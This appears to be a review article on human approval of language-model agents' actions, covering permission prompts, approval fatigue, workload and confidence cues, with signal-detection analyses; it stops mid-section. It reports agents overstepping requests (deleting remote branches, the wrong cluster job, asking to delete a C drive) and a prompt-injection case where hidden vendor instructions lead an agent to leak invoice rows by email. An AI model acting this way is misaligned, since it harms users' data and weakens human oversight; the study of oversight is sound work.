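# Human Approval of Language-Model Agents: Workload, Approval Fatigue and Neglected Confidence Cues

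## What a person approving an agent's actions has to judge

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a file editor. Because a wrong step can delete files, leak data or spend money, many agent programs ask a person to allow or refuse certain actions before taking them. Each request is called a permission prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they analysed.

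How well human approval works as a safeguard depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each prompt. Workload, the demand that all of a person's concurrent tasks place on attention and working memory, can leave little of either for a prompt. Reviewers may also check less carefully as prompts accumulate, which is called approval fatigue whether the cause is tiredness, habit or a sensible economy of effort. One possible aid is a confidence flag, a mark on each proposed action that shows the reviewer how likely the agent is to be right about it.

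### One command through the loop

A coding agent works in a cycle, which Anthropic documents for its agent Claude Code. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then replies with text, tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. It runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. This small repair takes five tool calls, and a larger job can take dozens.

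The permission prompt appears after the model proposes an action and before the program executes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Commands that only read, such as listing a directory, run without a prompt. Anthropic's documentation gives an example prompt for a test run, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a line stating that the command requires approval. The person can answer yes, answer yes and stop further prompts for commands of that form, switch to auto mode, or answer no. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic notes that new interactive sessions now start in this mode.

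If the person approves a command, it runs and its output goes back to the model. If they refuse and add a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. Refusing without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. A refusal with a reason therefore rules out only that command, and the model may next propose another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, recommends that tools let people reject an approach as well as a single action.

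### What the prompt leaves to the reader

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder case than running a test suite, taken from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Developers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with colleagues through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a delete command.

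To judge that last command, the person approving it has to work out what it would do, and the text of a command is often a poor guide to its effects. A pattern can match any number of branches, and the prompt may not show whose they are or whether they hold unfinished work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. Its plainest example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The problem is harder for people outside software, because they can't tell from a tool's technical name what it does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, therefore grouped actions by consequences that anyone can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information,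 deleting something, and reading private information.

The person approving an action also has to judge whether the user authorised it. The request mentioned branches but not the server. The agent's account may well have had permission to delete remote branches, but that does not show that the user wanted them deleted. Under Anthropic's rule for its own automated reviewer, whatever the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A fixed list of forbidden commands cannot settle such cases. As Wang and colleagues point out, even a request to delete a project's temporary files is safe or unsafe depending on how the project is organised and how its owner works. The human reviewer has an advantage here, since the person who typed the request knows best what it meant.

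Sometimes a person can't tell from the command alone that an action is harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note induce the agent to fill a file called report.csv with the invoices' individual rows. The agent then asks permission to email that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data that the agent should not have put there several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, which a reader can spot in the proposed call itself.

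Last, the person needs to know whether the action can be undone. Git usually keeps the contents of a deleted local branch for a while. A deleted remote branch can be restored only if someone still has a copy, and the person approving the deletion may not know whether anyone does. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive. The developer prefers to carry out justified deletions by hand, and relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

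Developers seem to look for the right things. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third said they skim and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. These answers are self-reported and probably make respondents look more careful than they are. A developer who had asked for a clean-up of old branches, and who read only a title such as "Delete old branches", would see no mismatch with the task.

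### When a person can check

Approving each action is one of several ways to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the work began, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result afterwards. A checkpoint is any point at which the agent stops for a person to check its work, and its timing determines what the person can still prevent.

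With plan approval, the agent investigates and writes a proposal, and makes no edits until the person accepts it. A plan that read "delete stale branches here and on the server" would have exposed the misunderstanding before the agent changed anything. But a plan is general and may not name the branches, and in Claude Code the person who accepts it can let later steps run in auto mode, without routine prompts.

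Checking at the end suits edits to files under version control, since the reviewer can read the changes together and reverse the bad ones. It comes too late if the agent has deleted a remote branch that no one else has copied. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 52.3% check at the end at least some of the time.

Watching with the power to interrupt is even more common, with 69.2% saying they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they run. This protects better against gradual drift in the wrong direction than against a single quick command, and it works only while the person is watching. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers supervising coding agents, found that the developers do not monitor continuously. While an agent runs, some supervise other agents and others do something unrelated.

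Requiring approval for every action is the only way to guarantee a pause before a harmful command, but it also means pausing before a great many harmless ones.

### Reliability, confidence and risk

Designers could add several kinds of information to an approval prompt. A reliability display gives an automated system's overall record, for instance that an agent's actions are right 97 times in 100. It can help a person decide how closely to supervise that agent, but it is the same on every prompt, so it cannot show which action is wrong. A confidence cue indicates how likely the system is to be right in a particular case. A confidence flag is a confidence cue attached to a single agent action, perhaps as a percentage or a coloured mark. Agents also produce verbal hedges, such as "I think these branches are all merged". A hedge also concerns a particular case, but it has no fixed scale, so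 the reader has to guess how much doubt "I think" conveys.

A risk label rates how much harm an action could do. OpenHands, a platform for building software agents, can mark each action LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN before it runs, and lets developers require approval for every action, for none, or only for the risky ones. A HIGH label on a deletion means that a mistaken deletion would do serious harm, not that the deletion is a mistake.

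An agent's confidence in an action can be a poor guide to the action's risk. An agent that is unsure which file contains a bug may lose only a few seconds by opening the wrong one. Another agent may be almost certain, and correct, that its command will delete every matching remote branch. Anthropic describes this pattern as overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but takes a step beyond what the user would approve. The step looks like ordinary problem-solving, and the agent may have no doubts about it. An agent can be just as confident when it makes an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared branch is its own.

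A reviewer needs to know what an agent's confidence refers to. An agent could be 99% sure that a command will run successfully but only 60% sure that it is what the user asked for. Another incident in Anthropic's log shows where the second estimate would be useful. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it. If the agent had flagged doubt about that match, a reviewer would have learned something that the command did not show. Confidence flags are therefore most useful where the agent has guessed a detail, and least useful where it confidently oversteps. This assumes that an agent's stated doubts track its actual errors, which has to be tested empirically.

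### Counting catches and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be accessible in time, and the overseer has to be able to notice them. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such tasks, also provides a way to score how well the overseer does.

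The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer blocks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, or that a warning system flags. Prevalence is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful, and four reviewers go through them.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 90) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
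|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 93 |
| Discerning | 8 | 2 | 80% | 2% | 96 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of approval when harm is rare, because a reviewer who approves everything can make more correct decisions than a cautious one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Beyond Accuracy*, their study of language models that check other models' work. They point out that a single accuracy score combines how well a reviewer tells good cases from bad (sensitivity) with how inclined the reviewer is to accept or reject in general (response bias).

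The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic model, in which the evidence from harmful cases and the evidence from harmless ones form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. To estimate it,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

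where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. The cautious reviewer scores about 2.1 and the lenient reviewer about 2.0. They can tell harmful from harmless almost equally well, and differ mainly in how much suspicion they need before they refuse. The discerning reviewer scores about 2.9 and really does see more.

Actual reviewers can do worse. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 requests that broke the user's instructions and 110 of 120 that did not. They therefore caught 45% of the bad requests and raised false alarms on 8% of the good ones. Half the requests were bad, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary work, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions after two for practice.

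How often a warning is correct depends on how common harmful actions are. If a flag marked 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, then at the table's prevalence, 8 of every 17 marked actions would be harmful. If only one action in 100 were harmful, about one in thirteen marked actions would be, and a reviewer would have some reason to learn to disregard the flag.

A confidence flag could raise a reviewer's sensitivity by directing attention to the actions that deserve it. It could instead shift response bias, so that the reviewer refuses more of the actions the agent marks as doubtful and approves those it marks as sure, even when the agent is confidently deleting the wrong branches. It could also have no effect because the reviewer doesn't look at it. This is a serious possibility, since Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the reviewer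 may have a second agent running in another window. The question is whether a flag changes what this busy, habituated reviewer does, and whether the reviewer then stops more of the actions that should be stopped.

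## How workload draws attention away from reliability displays

A developer who supervises several agents is in roughly the position of a pilot or a control-room operator, who has to check the automation occasionally while something else needs attention now. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested many people in this position and find fairly consistently that people look less at automation when another task gets harder. There is much weaker evidence that busy people also ignore displays of how reliable or confident the automation is. In one eye-tracking study, drivers who were given a confidence display and a distracting side task looked at the display a great deal.

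### What a glance is worth

Theories of multitasking treat attention as a limited supply of mental energy that a person divides among tasks. In the usual version, which Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, sets out, performance holds up while the supply exceeds what the tasks demand and suffers once it doesn't. A person who can't attend to everything has to choose. On the expected-value account of attention, people tend to look where a look is likely to pay most. A look at a display is worth making when

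p × g > c,

where p is the chance that the look reveals something that changes what the person does, g is the gain from that change, and c is the cost of the look, including whatever goes wrong or gets delayed elsewhere in the meantime.

Suppose a developer is fixing a bug in one window while an agent runs in another. One in every 200 looks at the agent's window reveals a mistake that would take half an hour to repair, so each look saves nine seconds on average. A look that takes two seconds is therefore worthwhile. If the bug gets harder and the developer needs 20 seconds to refocus after each look, looking is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent is as likely to go wrong as before. It would be worthwhile again if the mistake took a whole day to repair.

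Few people do this calculation, but their looking habits can approximate it. A widely used model, called SEEV after its four terms, predicts that people look at a display more often the more it stands out (salience), the less effort it takes to look at (effort), the more often it changes (expectancy) and the more it matters (value). Salience differs from the other three because it draws looks without any judgement of what a look is worth. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues distinguish attention that people direct according to their goals and knowledge from attention captured by a conspicuous signal, such as a flashing light, which can draw a look from someone who had no intention of checking.

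Kunze and colleagues cite a definition of complacency as an active shift of attention from automation to manual tasks when workload is high. They point out that people have good reason to make this shift when the automation is highly reliable. But even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures that happen between checks.

The figure on a reliability display hardly changes between prompts, so a second look almost never changes what the reviewer does. A reviewer who reads it once and then ignores it loses little. A confidence cue gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking, provided it varies from one action to the next.

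### Looking less when the other task gets harder

Much of the evidence comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that simulates several of a pilot's duties on one screen. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square. In the monitoring task, the participant watches four engine gauges with the help of a signalling system, which shows a red box when it detects a fault and a green one otherwise. Experimenters can make the tracking harder and set how often the signalling system is wrong.

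Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) used this program to test how a harder tracking task affects people's eye movements and their trust in the signalling system. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) describe that experiment in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, which set out to replicate and extend it. The signalling system was right 70% of the time at both levels of difficulty. When the tracking needed more frequent corrections, participants looked less at the monitoring task and gave the signalling system lower ratings for what it did and how it worked, though not for its purpose.

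The system's reliability had not changed, so it cannot explain the drop in trust. Karpinsky and colleagues reasoned that people who look at the system less see less of what it does, and so misjudge it. Distrust could also cause people to look at it less. In the first of their two experiments, a statistical analysis supported this second account, in which workload lowers trust and lower trust reduces attention, but the second experiment did not reproduce the result.

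A later experiment by Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. The researchers added a fuel-management task and analysed data from 34 students. Every student did one block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. Each block lasted 20 minutes and contained 40 alerts, 28 genuine and 12 false. The researchers also set one group tracking targets better than their own practice results, which put tracking first, and the other group targets worse than theirs, which left more attention for everything else.

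| Measure | Easy tracking | Hard tracking | Tracking relaxed | Tracking put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time on the tracking task | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Looking time on the monitoring task | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Time to respond to a genuine alert | 2.83 s | 3.34 s | 2.42 s | 3.75 s |
| Errors on genuine alerts | 6% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

When tracking was harder, students spent about a sixth less time looking at the monitoring task, responded half a second more slowly and had an error rate half again as high. The difference between students with a relaxed tracking target and those with a stricter one was larger than this on all three measures. This fits the expected-value account, in which people respond to what a task is worth as well as to how demanding it is. It also suggests that some of the neglect was a choice, since students with the relaxed target spent more time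 on the automation.

Workload affects trust less consistently than it affects visual attention. In the 2022 experiment, students with the relaxed target rated the signalling system's performance at 45.5 after easy tracking and 40.4 after hard tracking, on a scale from 5 to 60. Those who prioritised tracking rated it 42.8 both times, although they looked at the monitoring task least. A second trust questionnaire given to the same students showed no clear effect.

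Perceived risk may change how workload affects trust. In their 2019 experiment, Sato and colleagues told half of their 40 participants that poor performance would mean repeating the session. Overall, trust was about the same under high and low load. Participants who had not heard the threat tended to trust the system's performance less when tracking was hard than when it was easy (42.8 against 46.3), while those who had heard it tended to trust it more (48.5 against 45.2). The data favoured a difference between these two patterns by a factor of between four and five, which is moderate evidence, but the evidence for either change alone was weak. Participants also rated their workload at about 50 in both conditions, so the harder task did not feel harder to them. The group's 2022 paper reverses the result, reporting that trust fell only when people perceived high risk.

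The same laboratory found a similar pattern in a further experiment. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking, but not trust*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) found that more interruptions changed how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. Someone's stated trust in an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they are watching it.

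In these experiments, people looked less at the automation's work, meaning the gauges and the warning boxes. The screen did not show that the signalling system was right 70% of the time. In the 2019 experiment, participants knew beforehand that the system was imperfect, but not how imperfect. These results are good evidence that busy people monitor automation less, but they can't show that busy people neglect a reliability display, because the experiments didn't include one.

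### Equal attention to unequal automation

If people divided their attention by expected value alone, they would watch less reliable automation more closely. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to supervise three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Each participant worked under both high and low workload.

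Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when workload was high. They also failed to notice its misses, when it overlooked something, about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. But they looked at the three displays about equally often throughout the experiment, and their success at detecting failures hardly varied with reliability. Automation that is right 70% of the time fails six times as often as automation that is right 95% of the time, so participants should have looked at the less reliable automation much more often, other things being equal.

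Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several automated displays trust or distrust the system as a whole by default. The participants may not have worked out which display was worst, or they may have found it easier to scan all three in turn. Either way, the finding is evidence against a simple version of the expected-value account, because people can only weigh differences they have noticed.

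The percentages in this experiment describe how well the automation worked. The experiment did not test an on-screen reliability figure, so it does not show that people disregard one. If anything, it strengthens the case for a reliability display, since people evidently did not adjust to differences in reliability without one. A label identifying the worst agent might help a developer who is running three of different quality, but nobody has shown that a label would work in this setting, least of all under high workload.

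When an agent assigns high confidence to a harmful command, no confidence flag appears. In that respect, the error resembles an automation miss, a kind of failure that Foroughi's participants were much worse at detecting.

### What it costs to read a display

How much attention a display takes from other work depends on how quickly a person can read it. In the first of two studies, Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, measured this for 11 ways of showing a system's confidence. One was a plain number. The others were a bar, a pie chart, a coloured patch, a set of worded categories and a cartoon face, each shown with and without the number beside it. Every display showed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and participants pressed one of three keys to report the level. They did this first on its own and then while playing a block-matching game similar to Tetris, which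 Price told them to prioritise. The displays appeared at unpredictable intervals of 30 to 40 seconds.

The 29 participants took longer to read the displays while playing the game. Reading time rose from 1.09 to 1.60 seconds for a pie chart with its percentage, and from 1.06 to 2.01 seconds for worded categories with a number. Accuracy fell reliably for eight of the 11 displays. The plain bar had only three possible values, so guessing would have been correct in two of its six appearances. During the game, participants identified it correctly about four times on average.

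During the game, participants read the pie chart faster and the coloured patch more accurately when these displays included a number, but Price found no general benefit from adding numbers. The cartoon faces, meant to exploit people's ability to read expressions without effort, were slower to read than the numbered pie chart.

These results measure the burden of reading a cue under load. They provide little evidence about whether people would choose to read it, because Price required an answer to every display. Participants also only had to name the level of confidence. Deciding whether to accept a piece of advice would presumably have taken longer.

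A display might also take up attention just by being on the screen. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) report this effect in 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions with the Army's version of the NASA task battery, in which automation could take over any of the tasks. The automation took over by itself in some sessions and only suggested doing so in others. Two of the sessions included an extra panel that showed the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in or hand a task back, and gave the aviator some control over these decisions. In an analysis that combined ten measures of workload, the panel had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.002), which Vogl and colleagues interpret as an increase. They advise designers to leave such information off the screen in demanding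 phases of flight, and to avoid persistent confidence readouts in particular.

It is doubtful that the experiment supports this advice. The panel did not show how confident the automation was, so the experiment did not test a confidence readout. The aviators rated their workload practically the same with the panel (61.0 out of 100) as without it (61.4). When the ten measures were taken one at a time, only two differed reliably, an index of multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights. Vogl and colleagues list better averages with the panel for both, at 0.80 against 0.63 for multitasking and about 67 against 65 for the lights. Unless they listed the scores incorrectly, these figures contradict the conclusion that the panel overloaded people. The gaze measures cover scanning in general and looks at the individual tasks, so they don't show whether the aviators ignored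 the panel.

There is better evidence that the position of a display matters. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports an experiment in which drivers of a semi-autonomous car received requests to take back control while they were busy with another task. Drivers missed three requests on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's line of sight, and 15 on a head-down display. They also missed more requests while entering a destination (11) than while doing a visual search (7). These requests called for immediate action. A confidence cue is usually less urgent, so people would probably miss it at least as often if it were outside their line of sight.

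### Tests with a confidence display on the screen

To test whether busy operators ignore a confidence display, researchers need to vary workload, add or remove the display, and record whether people look at it. Kunze and colleagues did the last two but did not vary workload. In their simulator, 34 drivers took a 20-minute motorway trip in an automated car while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Intermittent fog made the car's sensors less reliable. One group had a display on the instrument panel that showed the car's uncertainty as a beating heart, and the other group had no such display. The heart rate ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Near the end, the car met a stopped vehicle and asked the driver to take over, leaving seven seconds to do so.

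The drivers did not neglect the display, looking at it 12% of the time before the takeover request. When the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by about 22 percentage points and they looked more at the road, whereas drivers without the display did not significantly change how they divided their attention. Drivers with the display also took over more safely. At the closest point they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and they swerved less sharply.

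Watching the display took attention away from the search tasks. Drivers with the display completed fewer of them, even when the car's certainty was highest. They reported more effort, though not more of the other kinds of workload on the questionnaire, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking over a longer period if the car was performing safely. They cite Large and colleagues (2017), who found that prolonged monitoring of a visual uncertainty display led people to miss changes in it. This finding is closer to neglect of the cue itself than anything in the research on task load, but the suspected cause is time spent watching rather than a harder second task.

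All the drivers had the same search task, so the experiment can't show whether a harder one would have drawn their eyes away from the heartbeat. The conditions also favoured the display, because the researchers had explained it beforehand, the trip was short, and the colour change captured attention at the right moments. The result does rule out the strong claim that people with a demanding side task will not look at a confidence display.

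People sometimes monitor automation less without neglecting it. Kunze and colleagues describe an earlier driving study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), who displayed the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. A person who can rely on a cue to show when the automation needs watching can watch it less the rest of the time. A researcher who measured only how long drivers looked at the road would have mistaken this for complacency.

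Price describes two older experiments that varied task load and gave people information about confidence. In one, McGuirl and Sarter tested a system that advised on how to deal with ice on an aircraft in flight. Some participants knew only its overall reliability of 70%, while others saw its confidence in each case, along with its recent history. Participants who had only the overall figure were more likely to follow bad advice, especially when task load was high. The advantage of the updated display therefore seems to have grown under load, when it should have shrunk if busy people had ignored the display.

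There was also a hint, although it is hard to interpret, that the confidence display drew attention away from other tasks. McGuirl and Sarter asked participants to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once a session, and every participant missed it with either kind of display. They took this to mean that the confidence display had not added to the burden on attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't show a difference between the conditions, and this seems right.

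The other experiment, by Spain and Bliss (2009), used a target-detection task and showed confidence as a coloured bar with a number. Participants followed the system's advice more often when its confidence was high, and also when workload was high. High workload seems to have shifted their response bias towards accepting whatever the system recommended. For a busy person approving an agent's actions, that could be as dangerous as not looking at the confidence display, but it is a different problem that a more visible flag would not necessarily fix.

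In driving, the closest to a full test is an online simulation by Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat display.) Sixty participants went through scenarios with different traffic and side tasks, with and without an early alert that the car might soon need help. Participants felt better prepared with the alert, but it made switching tasks only modestly easier, and switching remained hard under high distraction. The benefits are mainly in participants' ratings. An alert is also harder to overlook than a figure that a person has to go and read.

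None of these experiments directly supports the claim that high workload makes people ignore reliability or confidence displays. The eye-tracking studies with the NASA task battery show less monitoring of automation, Price shows slower and less accurate reading, and the experiments with a confidence display mostly show people using it. The claim could still be true of a dull, permanent readout over a long working day, which none of these experiments tested.

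Designers can make reliability displays easier to check. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) replaced the heartbeat display with one that drivers could take in with peripheral vision, which reduced the number of monitoring glances and drivers' reported effort. A flag inside a permission prompt has a similar advantage, since a person who reads the prompt is already looking where the flag appears.

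No one in these experiments was approving a language model's actions, so applying the results to permission prompts requires inference. At the speeds Price measured during the game, reading 100 flags would take about three minutes, so reading time alone is unlikely to deter a busy developer. Acting on a flag that signals doubt can take longer, because the developer may have to open a script to see what it does or find out who owns a branch. A developer who has no time for these checks gains little from knowing that the agent is unsure and, on the expected-value account, would have little reason to keep reading the flags.

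## What confidence cues change when people notice them

People who notice a confidence cue usually act on it, accepting more advice marked as confident and rejecting more marked as doubtful. But they often get no better at telling good advice from bad. The clearest benefits come from experiments in which people juggled several tasks and used the cue to decide what to check.

### Rejecting whatever looks doubtful

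The icing experiment from the previous section is among the strongest evidence for showing confidence case by case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice. Half the pilots saw the network's confidence, continually updated, while the others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. They also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely and were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

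Part of this success may have come from a simple rule. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) notes that the pilots commonly rejected low-confidence advice every time. The network's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who followed the rule were therefore right about three-quarters of the low-confidence advice without having to examine it, but they also rejected the quarter that was correct.

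The same rule would probably work badly for a person approving an agent's actions. Suppose that three in ten of the actions an agent marks as doubtful are harmful. A person who refused them all would block seven harmless actions for every three harmful ones, and would soon have good reason to stop refusing them all.

### A cue that moved decisions but not accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a confidence cue more fairly, by including a comparison group that had no cue. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a robot boat, to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle for each mission and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation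 or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a label showing that the adviser was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students had learned that these labels meant 60% and 90%. In every 100 missions, 30 of the 50 "somewhat" recommendations were right, as were 45 of the 50 "highly" recommendations. These conditions favoured the cue, because it was accurate, easy to read and displayed in the same window as the advice.

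The experiment also tested the effect of showing the reasons for the advice. Every student did half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one, which showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

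| Measure | No label | Label | "Somewhat" | "Highly" | Basic display | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice refused | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% | 72% | 73% |
| Right advice refused | 12% | 11% | 13% | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

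The students noticed the labels. When the label was "somewhat" rather than "highly" confident, they refused more of the wrong advice and more of the right advice, took 1.7 seconds longer and found the work slightly more demanding. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not reliably change. Over all 200 missions, the group with labels did no better than the group without them on any measure, including trust and ease of use. Going by the rates in the table, about 85% of decisions were right with labels and 84% without.

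The results also imply that the students got about 88% of the "highly confident" missions right. The adviser was right on 90% of these, so the students would have done slightly better by accepting all its advice on them. Human checking was much more useful on the "somewhat confident" missions, where the students got about 82% right and the adviser 60%.

Showing the reasons raised students' sensitivity, sped up their decisions, lowered their workload and increased their trust. But nearly all of the improvement in sensitivity came from accepting more of the right advice. The share of wrong advice they refused barely changed. Similarly, a person approving an agent's actions would refuse fewer good actions but catch about the same share of bad ones. That would be useful, but the purpose of a safeguard is to catch bad actions. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that explanations can also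 lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the two kinds of information to work together, with a doubtful label prompting people to study the reasons more closely, but they found no such effect on accuracy. The students had no other task, and half the advice carried the doubtful label. The researchers suggest that a cue might matter more to people who are short of time, or have a different effect if doubtful labels were rare.

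### More refusals without better judgement

Invented numbers can reproduce the same pattern. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions and is unsure about 100 of them. Of the doubtful actions, 20 are wrong, compared with 10 of the 100 it is sure about. Without flags on the doubtful actions, the reviewer refuses half of the wrong actions and a tenth of the right ones in both groups. With flags, the reviewer reads each action as carefully as before but is more suspicious of the doubtful ones and less suspicious of the others.

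| Actions | Wrong actions refused | Right actions refused | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, no flag | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.3 | 82 |
| Doubtful, flag shown | 14 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 1.3 | 76 |
| Sure, no flag | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 1.3 | 86 |
| Sure, flag shown | 3 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 1.3 | 90 |

With the flag, the reviewer stops four more wrong actions among the doubtful ones, but also refuses ten more right ones. Sensitivity (d′) stays the same because the reviewer has learned nothing new about any particular action. If the flag had instead prompted the reviewer to open a script and check what it did, the reviewer might have refused the same 14 wrong actions but still only 8 right ones, and d′ would have risen to 1.8.

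Over all 200 actions, with the flags, the reviewer stops two more wrong actions but needlessly refuses four more right ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 168 to 166. The flags still reduce total harm if letting a wrong action through does more than twice as much harm as refusing a right one. But among the actions the agent was sure about, the reviewer now lets through two more wrong ones, and has no reason to assume that these are less harmful than the others.

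A more skilful use of the labels would have helped Tatasciore's students only a little. In the bell-curve model of signal detection, a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should start refusing at a point that lies

ln(R/W) ÷ d′

standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves, on the side of the wrong advice. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and R and W are the shares of the advice that are right and wrong. The more likely the advice is to be right, the more evidence the person should demand before refusing it. For someone with a d′ of 1.9, the best threshold is 0.58 without labels, 0.21 for "somewhat confident" advice and 1.16 for "highly confident" advice. Keeping exactly to these thresholds would produce about 86% correct decisions without labels and 88% with them.

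The students' actual thresholds were 0.23 and 0.53, so they moved in the right direction, but only about a third as far as is optimal under the model. If they had moved the full distance, they would have refused only 42% of the wrong advice labeled "highly confident". When both kinds of mistake count equally, ideal use of a confidence cue can mean accepting most of the confident errors.

The labels added little because the students could already judge most of the advice for themselves. A person with no ability to judge it would have gained nothing from the labels, because even the "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong, so the best policy would have been to accept everything. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, however, low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so the display alone could change which answer was best.

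Most actions that an agent marks as doubtful would probably be harmless, so a doubt flag alone would seldom justify a refusal. It could still justify a check, because it raises the chance that a closer look will reveal something useful. A confidence flag lowers that chance, which frees time for other work if the person has any.

### When there is other work to do

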